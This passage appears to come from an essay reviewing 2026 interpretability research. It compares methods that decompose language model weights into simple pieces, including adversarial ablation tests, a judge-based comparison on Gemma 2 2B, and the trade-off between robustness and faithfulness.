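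In practice, methods that decompose weights also learn from data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary on any given text. The method uses the Pile, the model's training corpus, to learn which pieces are necessary. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when an adversary removes any combination of the unnecessary pieces.

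The adversary is there to prevent a trivial solution, in which the method creates a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. This decomposition would be perfectly accurate on the training data, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model and fails on new text. So even a researcher who cares only about the training distribution needs more than matching outputs.

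Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) argue that weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions matches the mechanisms a model uses. Their method therefore ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. To compare it with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, they trained both on 2 billion tokens and asked a judge to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which a piece was active and one from a different piece. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% with the other, which is no better than guessing.

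This suggests that activations are a useful guide to decomposing weights in larger models. But pieces score well on the test when their activating examples look alike, and critics of activation-based methods doubt that this similarity is evidence of a real mechanism. The older method was also developed on a model with only four layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that pieces which seem unnecessary on a text can still matter in combination. When an adversary searched for combinations of these pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The removals change the weights, so they don't show that any text would have the same effect.

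The researchers would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not to withstand every possible removal. An adversary can combine random interference from many unused circuits, and an explanation that included all of it would be much longer and barely more accurate in ordinary use. The researchers suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by asking which removals and inputs matter in practice. They would leave out circuits that matter only in extremely rare cases and accept an explanation that is mostly, not completely, faithful. This compromise is sensible for most purposes but risky if someone is searching for those rare cases.
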